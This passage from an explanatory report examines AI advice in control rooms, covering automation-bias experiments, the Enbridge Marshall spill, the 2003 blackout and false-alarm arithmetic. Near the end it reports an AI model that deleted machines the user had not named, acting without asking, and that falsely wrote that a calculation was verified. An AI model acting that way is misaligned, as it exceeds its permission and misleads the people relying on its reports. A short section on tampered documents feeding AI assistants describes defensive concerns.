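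The tasks used fixed data and no visible clock, so they were very different from an alarm flood. The results still suggest that a control room should keep its overview displays when it adds a language model, so that operators can check the model's answers against a network diagram that stays on screen. The managers' answers suggest the same. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot after checking it with another tool.

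### From students to professionals, from minutes to years

The time savings among students probably overstate what experienced operators would gain. The unaided students, who had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant, took more than four minutes to switch a valve to manual. An operator who has seen the same fault before may recognise it almost at once, so an aid may save less time. Professionals may also spend more time checking the advice, as the participant in the ACAT pilot did in some scenarios. But an experienced operator might gain more from an aid in a rare or confusing incident than in a fault with a standard procedure.

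Each formaldehyde scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes, so the experiment measured how people respond to an aid they have just started using. After years of shifts with it, they may have learned when to trust it or may have stopped checking it.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) separate these possibilities into four effects. Suppose operators handle 80% of difficult incidents well before they have ever had an aid, 90% when they first use one, 86% after a year of use, and 74% if the aid is then removed.

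| Effect | Comparison | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no aid | +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −4 points |
| Global | Long use against no aid | +6 points |
| Skilling | Aid removed after long use against no aid | −6 points |

A short experiment estimates only the immediate effect, which is 10 points here, and not the lasting benefit of 6. It would also miss any loss in people's ability to work without the advice. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed how people change as they keep using it.

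Switching the aid on and off for the same person can bias the results. Wang and Baiocchi show that this happens if people grow more reliant on the aid, tire of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. People also remember the incidents. When the ACAT participant repeated three scenarios without the tool, the times fell from 462–591 seconds to 150–194 seconds.

### What would settle the question

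A convincing trial would use professional crews and measure both outcome and awareness in the same incidents. For a grid, the outcome could be how long lines stayed above their limits and how many customers lost power. Freeze-probe questions, asked while the simulation is paused and worded the same for every crew, would show whether the crews understood why their actions worked. The trial would also have to include some incidents in which the advice is wrong.

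To measure change over time, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning participants to always have the aid, never have it, start using it on different dates or stop using it on different dates. A utility could do this with crews that already attend regular simulator training, and the crews that stop using the aid would show any loss of skill.

Such a trial would have to be large. With eight crews in each of two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.5, like the one on response time for the pressure fault, would take about 64 crews in each group. No single utility is likely to have that many, so several would have to share scenarios and scoring.

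Incident records from live use would show whether a benefit found in the simulator also occurs in practice. GridOptions, a switching adviser already in a transmission control room, is an obvious candidate for such a study. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that operators devised every action themselves before it was introduced, so there is a clear period to compare it with. However, a good record in day-ahead planning would be little evidence that AI advice helps during an alarm flood.

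Serious incidents are rare, so a single control room would struggle to measure whether an aid helps. If an aid raised the share of incidents that operators handle well from 80% to 90%, a study would need about 200 incidents with the aid and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A control room with ten serious incidents a year would need 20 years of records with the aid and 20 without it. Weather, demand and equipment would change in that time, and any of these changes could make the aid look better or worse than it is. If 20 similar control rooms adopted the aid at different dates and pooled their records, they could collect enough incidents in about two years. They could also use the rooms still waiting for the aid to measure changes that had other causes.

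## Do operators notice when the advice is wrong?

The advice in the trials described so far was mostly sound, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to bad advice. Automation bias can cause commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In the Seattle–Renton incident, an operator makes a commission error by accepting the assistant's claim that a meter is broken while the display shows both breakers open. If the assistant's alarm summary leaves out the low voltage at Renton, an operator who never opens the full list makes an omission error.

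People follow wrong advice for different reasons. Some never look at the contrary evidence. Others see it but assume the aid is more reliable, and others look at it without taking it in. Telling operators to check the gauges can help only the first group.

### Following the aid against the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the full design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds.

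Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
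| 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 3.92 wrong instructions followed (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Only one student rejected all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. The group with the aid still had the higher total score because the aid was right so often.

By subtraction, students with the aid handled about 5.6 of the 12 events on which it failed, while those without it handled about 11.8 of the same 12. People who obeyed the aid perfectly and did nothing else would have scored 88, so the students' own judgement added less than one point. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a measure of this contribution:

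gain = (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A)

Q_HA is the score of the person and the AI together, Q_H is the person's score alone, and Q_A is the AI's score alone. In Skitka's experiment, the gain was (88.67 − 88) / 88, or about 0.8%.

On average, the students thought that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Overrating the aid therefore does not explain why they followed it when it was wrong.

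The students took part for course credit and faced no consequences for mistakes, but professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a warning of an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, they said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

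The pilots later said they had done the less safe thing, though their choice could be defended because losing one engine is usually less dangerous than ignoring a real fire.

### Flawed advice on harder decisions

Choosing a remedy for a power grid problem is similar to planning a route. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave a tool for changing course in flight to 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met their limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools and also received a suggested route automatically at the start.

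In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio ran into widely scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. In groups of ten pilots, that route was chosen by one pilot who could only sketch routes, three who could ask for a suggestion and four who received it automatically. *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, an account of the same research, describes this as one design causing "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. With groups this small, a difference at least as large as four against one would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

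The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and Layton and colleagues found that they had not simply accepted the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion also worked out a different kind of route in detail. But several examined the alternative more critically than the suggestion. They rejected a western route because the display showed moderate turbulence near the end, then accepted the suggested eastern route by default, without asking how far the storms beside it might move. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route.

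The computer helped when its advice was good. In another case, winds made the northern route best. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

Experienced air traffic controllers also did better with a reliable aid and worse with an inaccurate one. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a tool that warns of conflicts between aircraft. When the tool was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In a second experiment the tool was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. The participants were fully qualified controllers doing a simulated version of their own job, so the study is closer to control room work than the student experiment.

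### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

Most of this research predates modern AI and involved aids much simpler than a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools. Much of its evidence comes from medicine, including an experiment in which physicians trained in AI used a language model to help with diagnosis. In another cited study, wrong suggestions about mammograms made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

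In the largest experiment they describe, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labelling data. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is very different from handling an emergency, but the result about effort is relevant to control rooms. If an operator can accept a redispatch plan with one click but has to build an alternative in another program, the design favours the AI's plan even when the operator has doubts.

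Bengio and colleagues write that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. None of the experiments described here gave wrong AI advice to professional grid or plant operators, so the error rates can't be carried over to a control room. Operators know their equipment far better than students know a simulated cockpit, but they also see far fewer errors to learn from. The students' aid failed about once every six minutes, while a good control-room tool might give sound advice for weeks. Bainbridge argued that people may be least prepared to step in when automation usually works.

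### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Operators can also reject a machine's correct warning. On 25 July 2010, staff at Enbridge's control centre in Edmonton, Canada, were finishing a planned shutdown of the Line 6B oil pipeline when it burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the rupture went undiscovered for more than 17 hours. In that time Enbridge twice pumped more oil into the line, which accounted for 81% of the spill.

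Alarms went off in the control room as soon as the pipe burst, but three shifts of operators misinterpreted them (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2012). The operators blamed column separation, a gap of vapour that forms in a pipeline when the pressure falls too low. A gap and a large leak can set off the same alarms because both lower the pressure and upset the balance between the oil entering and leaving. Pumping in more oil closes a gap, but it makes a leak worse. The first restart lasted an hour and the second at least 45 minutes (Michigan Public, 2012).

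Residents called 911 about a smell of petroleum before Enbridge's control room knew of the rupture, but the local emergency services did not know about the pipeline and so did not alert the company. Changes of shift at Enbridge added to the confusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012). Canada's pipeline regulator at the time, the National Energy Board, recorded that the control room learned of the rupture at 11:17 the next morning, from a call to its emergency telephone line.

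Enbridge's controllers had made the same mistake in 1991, when they attributed the signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. To prevent a repeat, the company adopted a ten-minute limit on operating a line while such signs remained unexplained. The Tyee (2012), which quotes the NTSB's account of the 1991 spill, reports that a manager who knew why the rule existed still permitted a third restart in 2010.

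### How false alarms weaken true ones

Pipeline safety expert Kuprewicz suggested that the staff might have doubted the alarms because false ones are common. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, he roughly estimated that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false when a pipeline has problems. Line 6B had also had three column separations in the previous 12 months, the latest about a month before the rupture, so the staff had a harmless explanation for the alarms.

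If 99 out of 100 alarms are false, an operator who dismisses every one will be right 99% of the time, and each correct dismissal makes the next one easier. But dismissing a real alarm can cost far more than shutting down for a false one. In a hypothetical example, an unnecessary shutdown costs $100,000 and pumping oil into a broken line costs $100 million. If 1% of alarms are real, dismissing an alarm costs $1 million on average, ten times as much as shutting down.

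Operators should also take an alarm more seriously if the usual remedy fails. In another invented example, restarting the pumps clears 95% of column separations but never clears the signs of a rupture. Before the first restart, the probability of a rupture is 1%. If the restart fails, the odds of a rupture become 1 to 99 × 0.05, or a probability of 17%. A second failure raises it to 80%, assuming that one failed restart does not make another more likely. People who keep returning to their first explanation fail to use this evidence.

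We can't tell from the accident how much false alarms contributed, because the staff also broke procedures and handed the problem from shift to shift. An AI adviser might not have done better. The line's recent records contained three column separations and perhaps no ruptures, so a model trained on them might also have recommended more pumping.

Engineers can't solve the problem just by making a detector more sensitive, because operators who get more false alarms may respond to fewer true ones. AI could help by distinguishing true alarms from false ones more accurately, but it could also make things worse by adding warnings to a screen that already has too many.

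### How often the advice has to be right

The formula used earlier to weigh the case for AI advice can account for both kinds of failure, following bad advice and ignoring good advice:

P = a × r + (1 − a) × c

As before, a is the share of advice that is right. Automation bias lowers c, the chance of success after wrong advice. False alarms make operators distrust the advice, which lowers r, the chance of success after right advice.

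Suppose, as an invented example, that r is 0.98 and c is 0.4. If the advice is right 95% of the time, then

P = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.951

Now take unfamiliar events, in which an operator without advice succeeds 75% of the time. Writing u for that unaided success rate, the advice breaks even when

a = (u − c) / (r − c) = (0.75 − 0.4) / (0.98 − 0.4) ≈ 0.60

So the advice has to be right about 60% of the time in those events. A tool that is right 95% of the time overall may still fall short of that, because the overall figure comes mostly from ordinary days.

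Skitka's experiment gives real values for the same formula. If silence counts as a failure, a was 0.88, r was about 0.94 and c was about 0.47. Students without the aid succeeded 84% of the time, so the aid had to be right about 77% of the time for students using it to do as well. It was right 88% of the time, which is why students did better with it despite their errors.

Catching wrong advice matters most when the advice is least reliable. In the invented example, raising c from 0.4 to 0.6 adds one percentage point to P when the advice is right 95% of the time, and eight points when it is right 60% of the time. But distrust can also lower P. Suppose a history of false alarms makes operators so suspicious that c rises to 0.8 and r falls to 0.6. With advice that is right 95% of the time, they would succeed in only 61% of events, fewer than with no advice.

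Time pressure hurts operators' performance with or without advice. If it cut c from 0.4 to 0.1 and changed nothing else, the advice would have to be right 74% of the time to break even. But if it also cut unaided success from 75% to 50%, the break-even point would drop to 45%. An emergency can therefore strengthen the case for giving operators advice even if it makes them worse at catching errors in it.

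### Remedies and what they achieve

In a follow-up with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka tested several remedies, including the obvious ones of telling people to check and adding a second person. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" on screen with every instruction.

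Only the explicit training about the errors measurably reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under the standard training. Those taught that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer than the standard group. The on-screen prompt and the second person had no detectable effect, and none of the measures reduced omission errors.

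The finding about pairs is worrying because many control rooms rely on two operators watching the same system. It is not conclusive, because the second student had to do multiplication problems as well as monitor throughout the session. A trained colleague with a clear duty to challenge the advice might do better.

After the training, students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The follow-up counted only errors, so it doesn't show whether trained students also rejected more good instructions. Suppose training raised c, the chance of acting correctly when the advice is wrong, from 0.4 to 0.7, but lowered r, the chance of acting correctly when the advice is right, from 0.98 to 0.93. Overall performance would then improve only if the advice was right less than about 86% of the time. Training takes place before the emergency, which is an advantage, but the operator still needs time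 to make the checks, and the students had only ten seconds for each gauge.

One way to reduce the problem is to ask operators to decide before they see the advice. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which making people think slowly and deliberately counteracted their habit of fixing on the first suggestion. The flight-planning experiment also supports this approach, since the pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose the bad one least often. But they also made mistakes that a computer would have avoided. One flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route would have.

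Having operators decide before they see the advice takes more time than any other remedy. An operator with 15 minutes to relieve an overload could write down a diagnosis before opening the recommendation, but the 37 seconds in the Spanish example would be too short. A company could require this step only for slower incidents, but operators would then lose the protection in fast ones, when they are most likely to accept advice unchecked.

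Explanations take less time, if they point to something the operator can check. "Line 3 has tripped because both its breakers are open" directs the operator to two symbols on the display. In an alarm flood, nobody will read a paragraph about how the model weighed 300 alarms, and it wouldn't show them what to check. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) mentions explanations and "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps that make people think before accepting an answer, as attempts to reduce over-reliance, but gives no figures for how well either works. A fluent explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

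A confidence figure is the quickest of these aids to read, so time pressure should affect it least. It helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In another invented example, ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the AI marks eight of those ten as doubtful. An operator who catches 80% of the errors among marked recommendations and 10% among unmarked ones will catch 6.6 of the ten. In an unfamiliar emergency, the AI might mark only one of the ten. The operator would then catch 1.7, because the high confidence shown for the other nine would discourage checking. With no confidence display, the operator would catch four if c were 0.4.

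A single reliability figure for the whole tool is even less useful in an incident. Skitka's students already believed that the aid was often wrong, but they needed to know which of its instructions were wrong.

Practice without the AI preserves the knowledge that operators need to recognise a bad recommendation. It takes no time during an incident, and operators who diagnose faults quickly have more time left to question the advice. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen within three months of the AI's introduction. That is a reason to expect practice to help, but it doesn't show how many more errors practised operators would catch.

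A company could at least find out whether its operators' skills are fading. Di Santi and Florida propose regular "AI-off" tests and a simple rate of change:

drift = (Q_H(t₂) − Q_H(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

Q_H(t) is a person's score without AI at time t. If a crew handles 80% of test incidents unaided in one year and 74% the next, the drift is −6 percentage points a year. The test scenarios would have to be equally difficult each time, or the change in score could reflect the scenarios instead of the crew's ability. The framework has been tested in a computer simulation, but not in a trial with people.

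### Planting errors in a trial

To measure c for real control rooms, researchers would have to give professional crews wrong advice in a simulator. The errors should look plausible, and some should be omissions, such as an alarm summary that leaves out a critical alarm. They also have to be rare, because crews who expect an error in every session will check far more carefully than they do at work.

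That makes data scarce. An obvious failure can change how people treat an aid more than a long run of good advice does, so a crew's response to its second planted error may differ from its response to the first. If each crew supplies only one clean result, a trial would need about 97 crews with the remedy and 97 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in c from 40% to 60%. Several companies would have to share the work, as with trials of whether advice helps at all.

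The researchers would need to count how often crews reject good advice, as well as how often they accept bad advice. Otherwise a remedy that makes crews doubt all advice would look like a success. They should also run each scenario with different time limits, such as 15 minutes and two minutes. A remedy that works only with the longer limit could still be useful for day-ahead planning, but a company shouldn't rely on it in an alarm flood.

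Companies could continue the tests after installing a tool. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which check whether staff depend too heavily on AI. On live equipment, a deliberately wrong recommendation could cause the kind of accident the drill is meant to prevent, so the software would have to block the operator's command before it reached a breaker or valve. Even then, the drill would distract the operator from the real system, so a simulator is safer.

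## How missing, false and unfamiliar data produce wrong advice

The harm from automation bias depends on how often the advice is wrong. A tool can be wrong far more often in an emergency than it is on average, because emergencies are rare and tend to disrupt the data the tool needs.

Suppose a tool assesses a grid 10,000 times, ten of them during emergencies. It is right 99% of the time in ordinary conditions and 40% of the time in emergencies, so its average accuracy is 98.94%. If a new version were right in every emergency, the average would rise only to 99.00%. A utility comparing the two averages could easily overlook the improvement in emergencies, which is the difference that matters most.

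A storm that brings down power lines can also cut the communications that report which lines are down. A substation's readings might be missing 1% of the time over a year but 30% of the time in a severe storm, so a test on ordinary days would include few such gaps.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

In 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with an estimated 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw that area and 36 others as regional coordinator. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), describes how both control rooms lost important software on the afternoon of the blackout.

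| Time | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO | The state estimator's result has too large an error, because its network model shows a disconnected line as in service |
| 13:00–13:07 | MISO | An analyst corrects the line's status and gets valid results |
| 13:31 | FirstEnergy | A 597-megawatt generating unit, Eastlake 5, trips |
| 14:02 | Southern Ohio | The Stuart–Atlanta line touches a tree and trips |
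| 14:14 | FirstEnergy | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software fails soon afterwards |
| 14:32 | FirstEnergy | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that tripped and reconnected; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:40 | MISO | Staff find that the estimator is not running automatically. They restart it, but it can't reach a solution |
| 14:41–14:54 | FirstEnergy | The main alarm server fails, then its backup |
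| 15:05 | FirstEnergy | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips, and the operators do not notice |
| 15:41 | MISO | Contingency analysis works again, but only when staff start it by hand |
| 16:04 | MISO | Both programs are running automatically again |
| 16:06 | Ohio | The cascade begins |

Just before 15:05, the grid could have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 components, including the Harding–Chamberlin line. After that line tripped, one more failure could cause serious overloads. Under the rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but its operators did not know the line had tripped.

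FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the failing machines and were working on the problem, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised that the system was faulty. The operators used their outdated information to discount warnings from outside. Most of the control system was still collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have searched the displays by hand, though slowly, if they had known that the alarms had failed.

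A missing data link kept MISO's estimator from automatically receiving the status of one line, so its model still included the line after it had gone out of service. To fix the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

By the time his colleagues found out, the Stuart–Atlanta line had also tripped, and its status was not linked to the estimator either. An engineer suspected that line, but at 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer kept trying to get a solution until about 15:29, when the operator called the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out. The outage had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area, but the line's wrong status in the estimator stopped MISO from seeing the danger there.

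MISO's early warning was effectively out of service for three hours and 49 minutes, during which the estimator would normally have run about 45 times. MISO still considered the software to be under development.

Better software alone might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy lost three of its main lines to overgrown trees, and it did not routinely run contingency analysis even when its computers worked. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That seems right about responsibility, but the operators could not use the hour between the Harding–Chamberlin trip and the cascade to fix a problem they did not know about.

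### When a silent monitor looks like a healthy grid

An alarm list with no new entries looks the same whether the grid is calm or the alarm program has stopped. One way to tell the difference is to estimate how unusual the silence is. If a control room receives 1,000 alarms a day at random times, the chance of none arriving in ten minutes is e^(−6.9), or about one in 1,000. Real alarms come in bursts, so long silences are more common than this, and a company would have to use its own records to decide how long a silence must last before it is suspicious.

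A heartbeat is more reliable. A separate program sends a test signal every minute and warns the operators if the signal does not arrive. The task force noted that an alarm system can be set up to signal its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not.

All of this software was conventional, but AI needs a heartbeat just as much, because a program that groups alarms can lose its input and show a short list that falsely reassures operators. The program should also show the time of the newest reading it used.

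AI can make a failure harder to notice. MISO's estimator either flagged a large error in its result or failed to reach a solution, so MISO's staff at least knew that something was wrong. A neural network normally returns an answer to any correctly formatted input, including hour-old readings.

A language model could have helped FirstEnergy's operators or misled them further, depending on the data it could access. If they had asked it about the neighbour's phone call and it could search only the alarm log, it might have replied that no line had tripped. With access to the measurements that the control system was still collecting, it might have found that the line had tripped and the alarm program had failed.

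### Failed and stale sensors

Missing values are often easier to handle than outdated ones, because a broken sensor that keeps sending its last good reading can look normal. A data-cleaning program can also hide a missing reading by filling the gap with an estimate. The AI then treats the estimate as a measurement unless the program labels it in the data it passes on.

Consider a water tank whose level sensor has frozen at 3 metres. Pumps add 300 cubic metres an hour, customers draw 100, and the tank's floor area is 500 square metres. The level should therefore rise by

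(300 − 100) / 500 = 0.4 metres an hour

An AI that relies on the level sensor might recommend leaving the pumps on until the tank overflows. A program that compares the sensor with the two flow meters could detect the fault much earlier. If the sensor's typical error is 2 centimetres and the program flags a discrepancy of three times that, it would detect the fault after nine minutes.

A simpler check for many instruments is to look for long runs of identical values, which are suspicious because a working sensor's reading usually varies slightly. The operator can't get the true level from either check, so someone needs to use a second sensor or go and look.

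Power grids have the same problem. The task force found that MISO was not using real-time data to monitor important groups of lines, which kept it from detecting that FirstEnergy's grid could no longer withstand another failure.

### An outdated network model

A network model can be wrong even when every sensor works. In 2003, North American companies shared line outage reports through a common data system, but no rule required them to report changes promptly. Some updated the status of their equipment only once a day.

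A program can detect many of these errors by comparing the readings with what the model predicts. In the Seattle–Renton incident, meters show lines 1 and 2 at 70% of their limits and line 3 at zero. If the model still has line 3 in service, three identical lines should carry equal power, and the best fit to the readings is 46.7% on each. With a typical meter error of 2 percentage points, the sum that state estimation tries to minimise is

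(70 − 46.7)² / 2² + (70 − 46.7)² / 2² + (0 − 46.7)² / 2² ≈ 817

If the model were right, random meter errors would produce a sum of about 2. The mismatch is unmistakable, but it could come from a wrong line status or a bad meter. After restarting the estimator, MISO's staff took about 50 minutes to confirm which line's status was wrong.

The comparison also needs meters in the right places. If the only reading were the total flow into Renton, it would fit the model with either two or three lines. An AI adviser should stop and report any mismatch it finds, but a good match is strong evidence only where there are enough independent readings.

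### Drift after equipment changes

A model can become less accurate when the company improves its equipment. In the earlier example, a model predicts that a transformer will be at 62 °C and flags any reading more than 4.5 degrees away. If the company installs better fans, the transformer might run at 58 °C under the same load. The difference is only 4 degrees, so nobody receives a warning that the model is out of date.

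Later, a fault heats the transformer by 8 degrees. Before the upgrade, the reading would have been 70 °C and the program would have flagged it. Now the reading is 66 °C, again only 4 degrees from the prediction, so the program misses the fault.

The errors reveal the drift when someone looks at their average instead of taking each one separately. A good model's errors should average close to zero. For n independent readings with a typical error of σ, the test is

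z = average error / (σ / √n)

With a typical error of 1.5 degrees and 100 readings, an average error of −4 degrees gives a z of about −27. A z above 3 or below −3 would be a strong sign that the transformer or the model has changed.

Retraining the model on recent data can hide a real fault. If a transformer is slowly overheating and the company retrains the model every month, the model learns to classify the rising temperature as normal. The company should find out why the average has moved before it accepts a new baseline, and it can start by checking the maintenance records.

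### Events missing from the training data

Past records contain few serious incidents, and simulation can't cover every possible one. The grid around FirstEnergy could survive the loss of any one of 800 components, but those components form about 320,000 pairs and 85 million groups of three. The 2003 blackout combined several line failures with faults in two control rooms. A designer could simulate millions of grid failures and still leave out the failure of an alarm program.

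A novelty detector measures how far current conditions are from those in the training data. It has to consider readings together. In a city with a lot of air conditioning, demand rises with temperature. Let x and y be the temperature and demand, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The squared distance from normal is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

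If temperature and demand have a correlation of 0.9, a day on which both are 2 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2, which is fairly ordinary. If temperature is 2 standard deviations above average and demand is 2 below, the distance is about 9. Each reading is plausible alone, but together they suggest a bad meter or a large number of customers without power.

This method would probably not have singled out 14 August 2003 if it had used only weather and demand. The temperature in FirstEnergy's area was a normal 31 °C, and peak demand was 12,165 megawatts, below the record of 13,299. A useful detector would also have needed data on the condition of the monitoring software.

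The approach has an engineering precedent in ISO 21448, a safety standard cited by Al-Refai and colleagues. The standard emphasises defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, detecting when it has left them and then switching to a safe fallback. But Al-Refai and colleagues list the lack of safety guarantees under distribution shift as a gap in all four fields they surveyed, including power systems. A high novelty score is a good reason to trust the advice less, but the advice can still be wrong when the score is low.

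### Correlation mistaken for cause

An AI that learns from operators' past actions can get the effect of an action backwards. Suppose a water company has a booster pump for a hilltop district. On most days the pressure there is 5.0 bar without the pump. When demand is heavy, the pressure would fall to 3.6 bar, so operators start the pump, which raises it to 4.2 bar. Because the recorded pressure is lower when the pump is running, the AI could conclude that the pump lowers pressure.

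The records now show an average of 5.0 bar with the pump off and 4.2 bar with it on. A model trained on them could learn that the pump lowers the pressure by 0.8 bar, although the pump raises it by 0.6 bar. The next time the pressure dropped, the model might recommend switching the pump off.

Statisticians distinguish P(pressure | pump on), the pressures seen when the pump happens to be on, from P(pressure | do(pump on)), the pressures that would follow if someone switched it on. Advice about an action should be based on the second, but records usually supply the first.

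Engineers can check such a recommendation against a hydraulic simulation, or switch the pump on and off on a quiet day and measure the result. They could also compare days of similar demand with the pump on and off, but only if operators had sometimes left it off when demand was heavy. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this mistake because the program tries actions in a simulator during training, but the program can still learn the wrong effect if the simulator is wrong.

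### Falsified inputs

An attacker can cause some of these problems deliberately. An accidental fault usually makes one reading disagree with the rest, but a capable attacker may make the false readings agree with each other. This makes consistency checks less useful, so operators need a source that the attacker does not control, such as a neighbouring company's meter or a gauge that a field worker reads.

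The false information may be in a document instead of a sensor reading. In the hypothetical example of the grid assistant and the tampered source, Thapa and colleagues add that other tools and automated workflows may reuse the false information. Several programs could then appear to confirm the same mistake, although they all got it from one source. The problem can also spread between companies that use the same supplier's model or reference documents.

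The researchers therefore recommend checking where information came from and keeping a record of which tools depend on which sources. With this record, staff who find a corrupted document can tell which other advice to withdraw. An operator in an emergency is unlikely to have time to do this alone.

### Why most alarms from an accurate detector can be false

Even a very accurate automatic check for bad data or real incidents can produce mostly false alarms, because real incidents are rare.

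A hypothetical detector checks the grid once a minute for a year, or 525,600 times. Ten real incidents occur, each lasting one check. The detector catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks.

| | Real incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the year | 10 | 525,590 |
| Alarms | 9.9 | 525.6 |

The operators receive about 536 alarms a year, of which about ten are real (9.9 / 535.5, or 1.8%). They get about ten false alarms a week, enough for them to start dismissing the real ones.

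The general formula, where s is the share of incidents that the detector catches, f is its false-alarm rate and b is the share of checks with a real incident, is

P(real | alarm) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The detector is right on 99.9% of its checks, but one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.998%. Average accuracy is therefore a particularly bad way to judge this kind of tool.

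The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 53,000 for half its alarms to be real. Adding a second detector might be cheaper than achieving that rate. If the second has the same error rates as the first, their errors are independent, and an alarm requires both to agree, there would be about one false alarm every two years and 95% of alarms would be real. But if 10% of each detector's false alarms come from a fault they share, such as the same broken sensor, only about 16% would be real. How much the second detector helps therefore depends heavily on whether it uses different data.

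The share of alarms that are real also changes with the weather. If incidents were 100 times as common during a storm, 65% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If the storm also damaged sensors and raised the false-alarm rate tenfold, that share would fall to 16%. These figures assume that each minute is a separate chance of an error. In practice, one bad sensor may cause a false alarm for an hour, which staff would experience as one long false alarm rather than 60 separate ones.

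### Invented facts and unreported gaps

Even with good data, a language model can add errors of its own when it reports what it has found.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In one case, a user allowed the model to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. In another case, the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not.

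These examples come from office computing, but similar mistakes could occur in a control room. An assistant that can't find breaker 12 might report on breaker 15. One that summarises an emergency procedure might include "open valve 3" but omit the condition that the backup pump must be running. Ordinary code can check for the first mistake by comparing the equipment names in the question and the answer. For a procedure, the operator needs to see the original page as well as the summary.

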